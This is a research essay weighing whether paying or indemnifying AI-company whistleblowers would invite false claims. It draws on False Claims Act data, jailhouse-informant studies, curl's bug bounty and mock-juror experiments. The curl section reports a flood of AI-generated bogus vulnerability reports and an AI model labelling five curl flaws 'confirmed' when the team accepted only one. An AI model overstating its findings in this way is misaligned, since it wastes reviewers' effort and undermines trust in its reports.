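The False Claims Act offers a better measure of quality, because the Justice Department investigates every suit and decides whether to take part. The department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, up from the previous record of 980 the year before. Its *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) reports that the government has pursued about 22% of these suits in recent years.

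Some of the other 78% had merit. Whistleblowers who carried on without the department won settlements and judgments worth $2.29 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. The coalition campaigns for whistleblowers, and much of that sum is probably a single $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen. That verdict was still under appeal, according to TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The rest would still show that the department turns down some good cases.

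The recent growth in suits shows most clearly what a reward can attract. Since fiscal year 2024, more than 45% of all suits have come from what the department calls data miners, companies and individuals who search public data for signs of fraud and have no inside knowledge. Many looked for fraud in the government's pandemic loans to small businesses. The department has obtained about 840 settlements and judgments over those loans, and it began more than three quarters of those cases itself. It takes this as a sign that whistleblowers' suits over the loans succeeded less often than its own. That is plausible, but the count is weak evidence without the number of cases each side began.

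Data miners don't work for the company they sue, so it cannot dismiss them or take back their equity. They risk little more than the cost of preparing the suit, and a share of the recovery can far exceed that. An indemnity would not attract them, because it pays only people who have lost something. This is an important reason not to assume that a compensation fund would repeat the worst results of a reward programme.

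### What happened when rewards grew

Researchers can't tell from a low success rate alone whether rewards caused it, because suits might fail just as often if whistleblowers earned nothing. To find out, they need to compare similar places where the reward changed at different times.

Dey and colleagues did this with 5,138 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012, including those that failed. Three appeals-court decisions in that period raised the amount whistleblowers in certain regions could expect to earn. A 1994 decision limited the government's power to block a settlement in a case it had not joined, a 2002 decision allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint, and a 2007 decision favoured penalties far larger than the damages. Courts in other regions did not have to follow these decisions, so suits filed there served as a comparison.

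After a decision, courts in the affected region received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit. The percentage of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the percentage that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. Whistleblowers were no less likely than before to have raised the problem inside the company first. Dey and her co-authors conclude that the extra money did not mainly attract meritless suits, since the department would have dropped those quickly.

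A rough calculation suggests this is encouraging. Suppose 28 of every 100 suits settled before a decision. If the 3% is a proportional increase, about 31 of 107 would settle afterwards. If all the extra settlements came from the extra suits, about three of every seven new suits would have settled, a higher success rate than before.

That assumption may be too generous. Dey and her co-authors point out that the 1994 decision made it easier for companies and whistleblowers to strike deals at the government's expense, which could have led the department to join more cases to prevent such deals. Larger damages and penalties also give a company more reason to settle and the department more reason to investigate, whether the evidence is strong or weak. So all three measures of quality might have improved even if the claims had not. But they would be unlikely to have improved if the new suits had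 been overwhelmingly bad.

The study also tested an increase in a reward that was already large. People who would invent a claim for money may have been filing suits before any of the three decisions. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of raising a reward than about the effect of introducing one.

Claims may be poor on average even if larger rewards do not make them worse. Fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement, which Dey and her co-authors read as a sign that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. In their earlier version, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) wrote that this raised "the concern that cash-for-information programs trigger many meritless allegations". The later version compared courts before and after each decision and did not support that concern.

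### Do these whistleblowers come out ahead?

People who stand to make a large profit have the most reason to exaggerate. Dey and her co-authors looked for signs of profit by tracing up to 1,168 employees who had sued. According to the lawsuits, companies dismissed more than a third of them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Whistleblowers' incomes were about $6,500 a year lower over the long term than those of similar colleagues at the same company. The estimate is indirect because it uses the median income of each person's neighbourhood.

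They put the expected reward at about $140,000, which would replace roughly 21 years of that lost income. On average, then, the rewards come fairly close to indemnifying whistleblowers. But most suits produce no settlement, so most whistleblowers bear the loss and receive nothing, while a few receive millions.

Some of the losses were temporary. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one. People whose careers had collapsed may have been less likely to keep a profile. The whistleblowers Kesselheim and his colleagues interviewed, who had accused drug companies, suffered much heavier losses.

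The comparison between a reward and an indemnity fails for AI staff, because a reward of $140,000 would have covered only about 8% of the $1.7 million that Kokotajlo expected to lose. A programme that paid a share of a large penalty could cover a loss of that size, but only if the company had broken a law that carried such a penalty.

### Who exposes fraud where rewards exist

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) approached the question by comparing industries in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%.

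Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care employees can earn a reward under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. The researchers found no evidence that this stronger incentive had led to more frivolous suits.

The gap is large, but the comparison cannot prove that rewards caused it. Health care staff may find fraud easier to recognise, or may care more about it because it can harm patients. The sample also left out cases that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for small sums. It therefore shows that employees expose more genuine frauds where rewards exist, but provides little evidence about how many unfounded claims they also make.

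Rewards may also prevent fraud. Heemin Lee of Baruch College studied companies covered by state versions of the False Claims Act or by the SEC's programme and found that such laws can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth. If they do, the share of tips that are true may fall even as the programme succeeds, as in the Hamburg embezzlement experiment.

### The case against rewards

Critics can accept all these findings and still object that innocent companies may settle. Even an innocent company must pay lawyers to answer an accusation, and its staff may spend years producing documents. If losing would mean triple damages, it may decide that settling is cheaper. The share of claims that are true would then be lower than the settlement rate suggests. If fewer than 30% of suits settle and some of those that settle are false, the government may be paying people to make accusations that are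 usually wrong.

Whistleblowers can also make false accusations without lying. Miceli and Near, who are among the critics Dey and colleagues review, argue that whistleblowers often misjudge what they have seen. An employee who notices an odd invoice may sincerely believe it proves fraud, and the prospect of an award gives that person a reason not to look for an innocent explanation. Rewards could therefore increase the number of mistaken accusations, and penalties for lying would not deter people who believe what they report.

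Rewards might damage trust inside companies too. QOSHE's *New whistleblower rules encourage a nation of paid informants* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that American agencies are moving from protecting people who report wrongdoing to paying for information. A manager who suspects that colleagues could earn millions by reporting a problem may stop discussing problems with them. Dey and her co-authors did not find that larger rewards made employees bypass their companies, but their data covered only people who went on to sue, so it left out anyone who raised a concern internally and saw it resolved.

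This is a serious argument against rewarding claims that take a lot of work to answer and are hard to check. It is weaker against the SEC's programme, where a poor tip usually takes up a little of an official's time and the accused company never hears of it. Nobody screens public warnings about AI this way, so the audience hears unfounded ones as well as sound ones, and may remember an accusation long after someone has refuted it.

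### Rewards, penalties and accurate courts

If large rewards tempt people to lie, penalties for lying might offset the temptation. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2021) models a court that judges the whistleblower's allegation and a possible second case over whether the whistleblower made it up. Both courts can make mistakes.

They found that where employers retaliate severely, rewards must be larger to persuade honest people to report, and penalties for false reports must be tougher. Courts must also be accurate enough to tell honest reports from false ones. Rewards may do more harm than good where courts are unreliable, whistleblowers are poorly protected, or penalties for false reports are mild.

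A simplified, invented example shows how the three parts fit together. An honest employee will lose money by reporting a real fraud. A dismissed employee has no job left to lose and is thinking of inventing a fraud. Both care only about their average gain. When an invented claim fails, a second court detects the lie half the time and imposes a penalty. That court never punishes an honest person.

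| Honest person's loss | True claims upheld | Invented claims upheld | Smallest reward that persuades the honest person | Average reward from inventing a claim | Smallest penalty that deters the liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 80% | 10% | $2.5m | $0.25m | $0.56m |
| $4m | 80% | 10% | $5.0m | $0.5m | $1.1m |
| $2m | 60% | 30% | $3.3m | $1.0m | $2.9m |

In the first row, the reward has to be $2.5 million because the honest person has an 80% chance of receiving it. The liar has a 10% chance of the same reward, worth $250,000 on average, and a 45% chance of a penalty. The penalty must therefore be at least $556,000. Doubling the honest person's loss doubles both the reward and the penalty.

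When courts are less accurate, as in the last row, honest people need a bigger reward because they win less often, and liars win three times as often. The penalty therefore has to rise about fivefold, to a sum few dismissed employees could pay. A court this unreliable would also punish some honest people in practice, so the reward would have to rise again to offset that risk.

An indemnity that repaid only losses caused by a warning would avoid part of this problem. The dismissed employee in the example lost nothing by speaking, so the fund would owe them nothing and they would have no financial reason to lie. People would still have a reason to lie if they could disguise an unrelated loss as one the warning caused. The fund would therefore need someone who could accurately judge what caused a loss, which may be easier than judging whether AI is dangerous.

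### Payment before anyone can prove the claim

American reward programmes get most of their protection against unfounded claims by paying only after a claim is confirmed. In the worked example, suppose donors promise to repay the whole $2 million of equity only if an investigation confirms the warning, and investigators confirm every real warning and one in ten unfounded ones. People who have seen the danger face a net cost of $0.5 million, and 35 of them speak, as they did with unconditional repayment. People who know they have nothing to report would expect to get back only $200,000 of their $2.5 million loss. None of them would give up $2.3 million to speak, so the 80 unfounded warnings disappear.

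People who are sincerely mistaken would still speak, since they expect an investigation to prove them right. If eight of the staff were mistaken in this way, seven would warn and then bear the whole loss. But 83% of warnings would still be real, the same share as when nobody was compensated.

The advantage shrinks if investigators often cannot reach a conclusion. If they could confirm only a quarter of real warnings, someone who had seen the danger would expect to get back $500,000, and 20 people would speak instead of 35. If they could confirm none, the promise would be worthless and only the original 15 would speak. Donors who wanted to hear from more people would then have to repay some of the loss without proof.

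Much of what AI staff might warn about falls outside the American programmes because it may not be illegal. The SEC could reward an employee who showed that an AI company had misled investors about a safety test. The False Claims Act might apply if the company had lied to win a government contract. Neither programme would have paid Kokotajlo for saying he had lost confidence in OpenAI, because he was not accusing the company of breaking securities law or defrauding the government. A new law could make particular safety failures punishable, and some proposals would reward people who report them, but a judgement about a company's future conduct would still not be a report of a violation.

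The False Claims Act also requires whistleblowers to keep their claims secret at first, which would defeat the purpose of many warnings. After about two years of secrecy, the cases that Dey and colleagues studied took another 1.3 years of litigation on average. An AI company might release several new models in that time. An employee who resigns may need money for rent and lawyers long before a court rules.

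The government has begun to pay whistleblowers somewhat earlier. In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme for tips about health care fraud and fraud on government benefits. It pays between $10,000 and $30,000 once a tip leads to criminal charges, without waiting for a conviction, and the whistleblower can still earn a larger reward later. Officials can therefore make a small early payment on weaker evidence than a large final payment would require. But prosecutors must have enough evidence to bring charges, and a prediction about AI would not give them any.

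Even a good forecast may never be proven. Suppose a researcher correctly warns that a company's plans carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Nine times out of ten, no catastrophe will follow, and a programme that waited for proof would pay nothing. Penalties for false reports would not help either, because no court could tell the researcher from someone who had made the number up.

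## How reliable are paid informants and bounty hunters?

Officials in the American reward programmes usually test a claim before they pay for it. In two other settings, testing is weak or laborious. Prisoners earn shorter sentences by testifying about conversations that nobody recorded, and people who report software flaws can write reports much faster than anyone can check them. Both settings have produced many false claims. An offer to compensate AI whistleblowers might also produce false claims if it shared the features that led to them in these settings.

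### Prisoners who trade testimony for leniency

A jailhouse informant is a prisoner who testifies about what another prisoner said in custody, usually a confession. *Law, Research, and Recommendations Regarding Jailhouse Informant Witnesses* (Mecikalski, Street and colleagues, 2025) lists possible benefits ranging from extra phone calls to money and lighter charges. American law forbids giving a witness anything of value for testimony, and in 1998 three appeals judges ruled that the ban covered prosecutors. The full court overruled them a year later, holding that the word "whoever" in the law did not include the government. Defence lawyers still cannot pay informants, as *Sometimes the Snitch Recants* (Heath, Stein and colleagues, 2023) points out, so an informant can profit only by helping the prosecution.

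Prosecutors in Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for four murders committed in 1996. Three informants testified at various trials that he had confessed to them. One of them, Odell Hallmon, had earlier testified for the defence that he had persuaded his sister to lie about Flowers for reward money. All three later admitted that Flowers had never confessed, and said that the prosecution had offered them incentives. Courts overturned all four of his convictions, and all charges were dismissed in 2020.

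*The truth about snitches* (Neuschatz, DeLoach and colleagues, 2021) examined 53 informants in 22 cases where DNA evidence later cleared the defendant. Their false accounts were often detailed. According to Mecikalski and colleagues, the prosecution's jailhouse informants gave an average of 4.5 details about the crime, such as the weapon used, and two thirds of those details were accurate. Informants can learn such details in several ways. In the late 1980s, Leslie Vernon White, a California prisoner, showed a television crew how he phoned officials, pretended to be a police officer and collected the facts of a case.

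Accurate details are poor evidence that an informant's central claim is true. A former employee of an AI company could similarly include real meetings and the names of real tests in an account of an invented incident.

Only 12.5% of the informants whom lawyers asked about incentives admitted receiving any. Most of those who gave a reason for testifying said it was a moral one. Heath and colleagues found evidence of a deal in about half of a larger set of cases. Some of the denials may have been technically true, because prosecutors can wait until after the trial to mention a reward. Still, the denials are a reason to be cautious when paid witnesses say that money played no part, as the 26 drug company whistleblowers told Kesselheim and his colleagues.

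### How many informants take it back?

Heath and colleagues studied the first 375 people cleared by DNA evidence in the United States. Jailhouse informants had testified against 55 of them, and in seven of these cases no other evidence supported the conviction. Those seven men spent a total of 121 years in prison.

At least one informant recanted in 13 of the 55 cases, or 24%. Nearly all the informants in these cases must have been wrong about the confession, since the defendants were innocent and few innocent people would boast of a crime. In the other 42 cases, no informant is known to have withdrawn the false testimony, so relying on recantations to identify false accusers would miss most of them.

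Nine of the 13 cases with a recantation had evidence of a deal, as did 19 of the other 42. Every case in the sample involved a wrongful conviction, so these figures can't show whether paid testimony is more likely to be false. The difference may also arise because informants who recant are more likely to talk about the deal they made. A recantation can also be false, since a prisoner may fear other inmates more than the authorities. American courts tend to distrust recantations and seldom grant a new trial because of one.

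### Why exonerations cannot give a rate of lying

The 15% figure (55 out of 375) is the share of wrongful convictions that involved a jailhouse informant, not the share of informants who lie. To calculate how often informants lie, researchers would need to know how many testified in all trials and how many told the truth. Fifty-five cases of false testimony could mean a very low rate of lying if informants had testified in 10,000 trials, or a very high one if they had testified in 60.

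Researchers also can't tell from the 15% alone whether informants make a wrongful conviction more likely. They would need to know how often informants testified in correct convictions. If that share were also 15%, knowing that an informant testified wouldn't help predict whether a convicted defendant was innocent. If it were only 3%, informants would be five times as common in wrongful convictions. Even then, informants might not be the cause, because prosecutors often turn to them when they have little other evidence, and those cases may go wrong more often whatever the informant says.

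The figure also depends on which cases are counted. Jailhouse informants appear in 8% of the exonerations in a national registry, but false informant testimony contributed to the convictions in almost 46% of the first 111 death row exonerations since the 1970s. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* (Cole and Schamp, 2026) describes a similar problem in research on forensic evidence, where most studies include only cases in which the evidence wrongly pointed to the defendant. Researchers can use such a sample to study how false evidence arises, but not to estimate how often it does.

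### Do incentives bring out truth or lies?

Laboratory experiments can measure false reports directly, because the researchers know what happened. Jessica Swanner and Denise Beike paired each of 129 participants with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. During an exercise, the computer appeared to crash and lose data, and the partner then either admitted or denied causing the crash. The researchers asked participants to sign a statement that the partner had confessed, and offered some of them an incentive.

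The University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information* reports that the incentive made participants no more likely to sign when the partner really had confessed, but more likely to sign when the partner had denied it. Beike concluded that it had brought forward "not the reluctant informant, but the opportunistic". When the partner really had confessed, some participants without an incentive added that the crash had been an honest mistake, for instance because the test was so fast. Participants with an incentive did not make these excuses for their partners. An AI whistleblower hoping for money might likewise accurately describe a failed safety test but leave out the innocent reason for it.

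The guilty partner only had to come back for another session. In an experiment described by Mecikalski and colleagues, Christopher Robertson and Alex Winkelman asked participants to imagine much higher stakes: they were in jail, and detectives wanted evidence against another inmate. The detectives made as many as four offers, rising from a reduced penalty to full immunity and financial support. When the other inmate had confessed, 94% of participants were willing to say so. When he had not, 7% were willing to lie for the smallest offer, and 20% by the time they had heard the largest.

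By these figures, a larger payment can weaken a statement as evidence. At the smallest offer, someone who had heard a confession was at most 13 times as likely to testify as someone who hadn't. At the largest offer, the ratio was less than five.

*A Snitching Enterprise* (Jenkins, Le Grand and colleagues, 2023) found similar rates. In one experiment, 27% of 99 people agreed to testify falsely at some point during a series of four offers. In another, 17% of 289 people agreed when given a single offer, either the smallest or the largest. A study in the United States, South Korea and Japan, which used real rules but student participants, found higher rates. Between 30% and 50% of innocent participants were willing to plead guilty, and up to 56% of those also falsely implicated someone else (Criminal Legal News, *Study Shows Innocent People Choose False Guilty Pleas and False Testimony*).

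Most people in the imagined jail refused to lie even for immunity and money, but a prosecutor needs only one willing witness. If 20% of prisoners would lie for a large offer, and ten prisoners who shared a cell block with the defendant decide independently, the chance that at least one of them would lie is 89%. Anyone who makes an open offer to a large group faces the same problem, including a fund for AI staff.

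These experiments are a pessimistic guide to whistleblowing for two reasons. First, nearly everyone who had heard a confession was willing to report it, so a larger payment could add few true reports but many false ones. When speaking up is risky, many true reports go unmade. In the Hamburg workplace game, for example, protection from dismissal brought out many more true reports, as well as more false ones. Second, the informant experiments tested only rewards, not indemnities.

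### How bug bounties work

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a security flaw in software. The finder sends a private report, often through a company such as HackerOne that hosts these programmes. The software's developers try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and pay if they accept the report. More serious flaws usually earn more.

Unlike a jailhouse confession, a software flaw can be observed by other people. A good report includes a small program that triggers the flaw, and the developers can run it without knowing anything about the sender. But checking reports takes time, which became a problem for the developers of curl.

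Curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions, according to *The pressure*, a 2026 post on the blog of Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. The project began its main bounty programme in April 2019. By the time the programme stopped, it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, or a little more than $1,150 each.

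### Why curl stopped paying

Stenberg announced the end of the bounty on 26 January 2026, and the programme closed on 31 January. He wrote on daniel.haxx.se that developers had confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities in earlier years. In 2025 the share fell below 5%.

He gave three reasons for closing the programme. The first was a flood of what he called AI slop, plausible AI-generated reports that described no real flaw. The second was that reports by humans were getting worse too, perhaps because AI had misled the people who wrote them. The third was that many reporters, he thought, cared more about proving a flaw than about helping to fix it. The project blamed the reward in its notice for tempting people to invent flaws "in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

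People were sending poor reports in the hope of payment long before AI made them easier to write. Six years into the programme, Stenberg counted 520 reports. Of these, 78 described real vulnerabilities, 104 described bugs that posed no security risk, and he had marked only 11 as AI slop. Most of the remaining 327 were wrong or irrelevant.

In July 2025, checking each report took three or four members of a seven-person team between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, according to CoClaw, which summarises an earlier post by Stenberg. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 person-hours for every real flaw it confirms, and if only 5% are real, it spends 30 to 240.

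The people who sent false reports lost almost nothing. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, the project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning someone did little because they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule worked a little better but did not stop the reports.

### What happened after the money stopped

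Reports fell sharply in February 2026, but the missing reward may not have been the only cause, because the project had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty, and the slop did not come back. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the number of reports had doubled and that nearly all of them now showed signs of AI assistance, but that the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered.

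| Period | Bounty | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | 2024 level | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | At least twice the 2024 level | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | Four to five times the 2024 level | About 15–16% |

Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for the recovery than the end of the bounty, because a poll by Stenberg found that dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser, saw the same change in the same period. Removing the reward may have driven away the people who sent slop, but curl changed its payments at about the same time as the tools improved, so we can't separate the two effects using its figures.

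The figures do show that people will send many claims without payment if sending them is easy enough. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by the time of a post on daniel.haxx.se (2026), whereas stack.watch's *Haxx* (2026) lists nine published for all of 2025. Reporters also kept exaggerating after the bounty ended. Curl has handled less serious flaws in public since October, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*. In an accompanying post, Stenberg dismissed the risk that someone might report a serious flaw there by mistake, writing that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Reporters may want public credit, or may honestly overrate what they have found.

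Even capable reporters often overrate their findings in good faith. In May 2026 an analysis by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) and the posts around it. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg told curl's mailing list that during one week in April the team had received seven reports of generally high quality and confirmed one.

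Even good reports can exhaust the people who check them. In July 2026, the curl team accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts, because its members needed a rest. If warnings about AI became as plentiful, journalists and regulators might have to ignore some sound ones too.

### Keeping weak reports out

Reports to three other open-source projects with bounties, Ruby, Node and Rails, changed little or fell slightly over the year before curl closed its programme, according to data that HackerOne gave Stenberg. He suspected that money was a large part of curl's problem, but he could not explain why curl had suffered so much more than the other projects.

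A programme can use reporters' records to decide whom to admit. HackerOne scores reporters on their past submissions, although Stenberg found the scores and other settings too weak to protect curl. Restricting a programme to invited researchers would filter more strictly, but most people who report flaws to curl are doing so for the first time, and many use pseudonyms, so an invitation list would shut out newcomers with real discoveries.

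A refundable deposit would make reporters lose money when their reports are rejected. In an invented example, a flaw earns $1,000, a careless report has a 2% chance of success and a carefully tested one has a 60% chance. Without a deposit, the careless reporter can expect to gain $20, which is worth having if AI writes the report. If rejected reports forfeit a $30 deposit, the careless reporter can expect to lose about $9, while the careful reporter's expected gain falls only from $600 to $588. The deposit works because its expected cost is higher for people whose claims are likely to fail, as Spence's theory of signalling requires.

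Stenberg considered charging reporters a fee but chose the simpler option of dropping the bounty. International payments and refunds would have created more work, and a fee might have kept out some people who had found real flaws.

AI whistleblowers can't build a record this way, because few people resign in protest more than once. But employment works somewhat like an invitation, since only people the company has hired can claim to have seen its internal work. Lost equity can also act as a deposit if donors repay it only after someone has confirmed the warning.

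### Where a departing AI employee fits

| | Jailhouse informant | Curl bounty hunter | AI employee repaid for lost equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does payment depend on what the person says? | Yes, the testimony must help the prosecution | Yes, the flaw must be real, and worse flaws earn more | Only partly, because the sum depends on the equity lost |
| Who can check the claim? | Often nobody | The developers, after hours of work | Investigators can check facts but not forecasts |
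| What does a false claim cost its author? | Usually little, as perjury charges are rare | Almost nothing | Often a reputation and a career in the industry |

An employee who is promised an indemnity has much less reason to exaggerate than an informant or a bounty hunter. Daniel Kokotajlo put his equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. A donor could have promised to repay him without knowing what he would say, and the sum would have been the same whether he expressed mild doubts or predicted catastrophe. This advantage would disappear if a fund paid more for warnings it considered important. It would also weaken if employees knew which warnings the donors hoped to hear, since informants guess what prosecutors want even without an explicit promise.

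An AI lab employee's claims are somewhere between a bug bounty hunter's and a jailhouse informant's in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can download curl's code and test a claim about it. When Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a serious flaw in September 2026, the curl team confirmed it within hours, and Tong's motives and employer made no difference. Outsiders can't download an AI company's internal test results, so they may depend on documents that the whistleblower chose or on the company's cooperation. An executive's private remark could be as hard to verify as a confession that an informant reports hearing in a cell.

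False claims harm a lab employee far more than they harm a bounty hunter, who can start again under another name. Former colleagues and future employers will remember a named researcher who invented a danger. But this risk does little to deter people who are sincerely mistaken or who have left the industry for good.

An equity indemnity would also have far fewer possible claimants than a bug bounty, because only people who held equity and lost it could qualify, while anyone with an internet connection can report a bug. The 500 or more people who may have signed OpenAI's exit papers by 2024 are about as many as the reports curl received in six years, and none of them could have lost the same equity twice. A fund would therefore probably have time to examine each claim properly.

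A fund would need that time because each claim could be worth so much. Kokotajlo's $1.7 million was nearly 1,500 times curl's average payment, enough to make an elaborate deception worthwhile for someone who could pass off an unrelated loss as one caused by speaking out. But a fund could at least check the loss against grant agreements, exit letters and their dates, even if it couldn't check the warning.

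## Do listeners trust paid witnesses less?

Listeners can reject a true warning or believe a false one because of what they think of the person who gives it. Psychologists have studied how people judge speakers who have something to gain or lose, mostly by asking students and online volunteers to play jurors. Payment made a witness less persuasive in some of these experiments and made no measurable difference in others. It seems to matter most when listeners can't judge the testimony for themselves.

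### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Listeners expect people to say what suits them, so when a speaker does, they can't easily tell whether the speaker believes it or just wants the benefit. If the speaker argues against their own interest, listeners tend to conclude that only the truth could have persuaded them. A politician who calls for stricter pollution rules in front of factory owners risks losing votes, and so seems more sincere than one who makes the same speech to environmentalists.

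*Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) measured how self-interest affects trust in a study of 66 students at Ohio State University. Some read the opening of a letter by Bill Johnston, a finalist for a scholarship that only one person could win. In one version he argued that he deserved it, and in the other that a rival did. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated his trustworthiness at an average of 1.86 when he supported his rival and 0.83 when he supported himself.

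Other students read that the scholarships would go to members of a single group. Johnston, who was Black and whose parents had not attended the university, argued either for minority students or for the children of former students. Arguing against his own group surprised readers but did not make them trust him more. His average rating was 0.87 when he argued against his group and 1.36 when he supported it, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up with 48 people also found no gain in trust. Petty and colleagues suggest that a person who goes against their group can look both unselfish and disloyal.

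An employee who criticises an AI company usually goes against both their own interest and their group's. If donors repay everything the employee has lost, the employee no longer makes a sacrifice but still appears disloyal. These results suggest that listeners might then find the warning surprising without finding the speaker especially trustworthy.

Trust also affects how carefully people listen. In an earlier experiment by Priester and Petty, the strength of a speaker's arguments made less difference to listeners when the speaker had gone against his own interest, most clearly among people who do not much enjoy thinking hard. Petty and colleagues found the opposite when 288 students read articles by writers who went against their own group's interest. Strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones, apparently because surprise made the students pay more attention.

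A large sacrifice can therefore help a bad argument as well as a good one. Someone who had lost $1.7 million might persuade many people with a weak forecast, while a fully compensated colleague making the same forecast would face harder questions. Compensation would hurt that colleague's credibility less if the forecast were supported by good reasons.

Listeners look for motives partly because they are bad at spotting lies without knowing them. *Juror Perceptions of Incentivized Informant Testimony* (Shaw, 2021) describes an analysis of 206 studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truth. They were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. In a later experiment, students talked on video about a class they had taken, and the researchers gave some of them a reason to lie. People who knew which students had a reason to lie correctly judged whether a statement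 was a lie more than 99% of the time, compared with 51% to 58% for people who did not know.

That result overstates how well motive predicts lying. Every student with a reason to lie had lied, so listeners could succeed by disbelieving all of them. Listeners who applied the same rule to whistleblowers would disbelieve every honest one who had accepted money.

### Experts who charge for their testimony

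Expert witnesses in American civil trials usually work for one side, which pays them for their time. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments on how jurors react to the fee. People acting as jurors heard scientific testimony in a civil case.

The first experiment varied the expert's fee and credentials. The second gave every expert strong credentials and varied the fee and how often the expert had testified before. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who charged a lot and testified often, and regarded them as "hired guns". The third experiment varied how complex the testimony was. High pay and frequent testifying reduced experts' credibility most when the testimony was complex. Cooper and Neuhaus's explanation is that people judge an argument directly when they can follow it and otherwise rely on clues about the speaker.

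Good credentials do not necessarily protect a highly paid expert from suspicion. According to NSF (1995), the American science agency that funded Cooper's research, experts with strong credentials who used simple language were the most effective, but very high pay could undermine them. Joan Hall, a legal scholar on the research team, suggested that jurors might think such an expert "is using his position to make money". *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* offers a similar explanation for why mock jurors accepted an insanity defence more often after reading testimony from a less qualified expert. That explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a senior AI researcher's standing might not prevent suspicion about money.

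Some people who work with expert witnesses think the problem is overstated. An article on JD Supra, a website for lawyers, argues that jurors regularly accept paid testimony and that pay tends to harm only experts who communicate badly. It also cites a 2021 study by Cunius that found no direct link between pay and credibility. Lawyers evidently believe paid experts can persuade, since they used experts in 86% of civil cases at the time of Cooper's research. But even a good speaker may struggle to make a technical dispute easy to judge.

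Many warnings about AI involve such disputes. Most people could understand a claim that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. A claim that a training method will produce a model with dangerous goals is much harder to assess, so payment may damage its credibility more. Few AI whistleblowers resemble experts who testify for a living, but one who accepted a paid job campaigning against the industry might start to resemble them.

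### Informants who benefit from testifying

Jailhouse informants often have more to gain from their testimony than experts do. But several experiments found that jurors convicted just as readily when they knew about an informant's reward as when they didn't. Shaw reviews this research, which started with two experiments that Neuschatz and colleagues published in 2008. Mock jurors read about a man accused of murdering three boys, and a witness testified that the man had confessed. The reward was five years off the sentence for a prisoner, or $10,000 for a member of the public.

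The reward did not significantly affect verdicts. Jurors in the second experiment rated a rewarded witness as more self-interested and less interested in justice, but not as less truthful. Two more experiments by Neuschatz and colleagues, published in 2012, also found no effect on verdicts. In one, it made no difference whether the informant admitted testifying for a reward in 20 earlier cases.

Later researchers found that rewards did matter. In *Secondary confessions*, Maeder and Pica gave 258 American adults a version of the same murder case, with the informant receiving six months, one year or two years off his sentence. Jurors convicted less often when he received any reduction, but its size did not directly affect verdicts. Maeder and Yamamoto also found an effect in a 2017 study of 569 people. Shaw then ran an experiment with 886 people.

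The table shows the percentage of jurors who voted to convict after hearing the informant. Shaw estimated the figures for the first four rows from the published results.

| Experiment | Participants | Informant not rewarded | Informant rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuschatz and colleagues, 2008, students | 168 | 76% | 71% |
| Neuschatz and colleagues, 2008, community members | 177 | 53% | 58% |
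| Neuschatz and colleagues, 2008, second experiment | 254 | 73% | 80% |
| Neuschatz and colleagues, 2012, first experiment | 172 | 71% | 70% |
| Neuschatz and colleagues, 2012, second experiment | 229 | 66% | 70% |
| Maeder and Pica | 258 | 63% | 39% |
| Maeder and Yamamoto | 569 | 44% | 35% |
| Shaw | 886 | 49% | 39% |

Only the differences in the last three rows are statistically significant. The earlier experiments were probably too small to be conclusive. Researchers need about 380 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 49% to 39%, and Neuschatz and colleagues had about 70 to 100. But small samples alone do not explain why conviction rates rose slightly in three of their five comparisons. Shaw points out that most of these jurors were students, who seem more willing to convict than adults recruited online.

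### Does the size of the reward matter?

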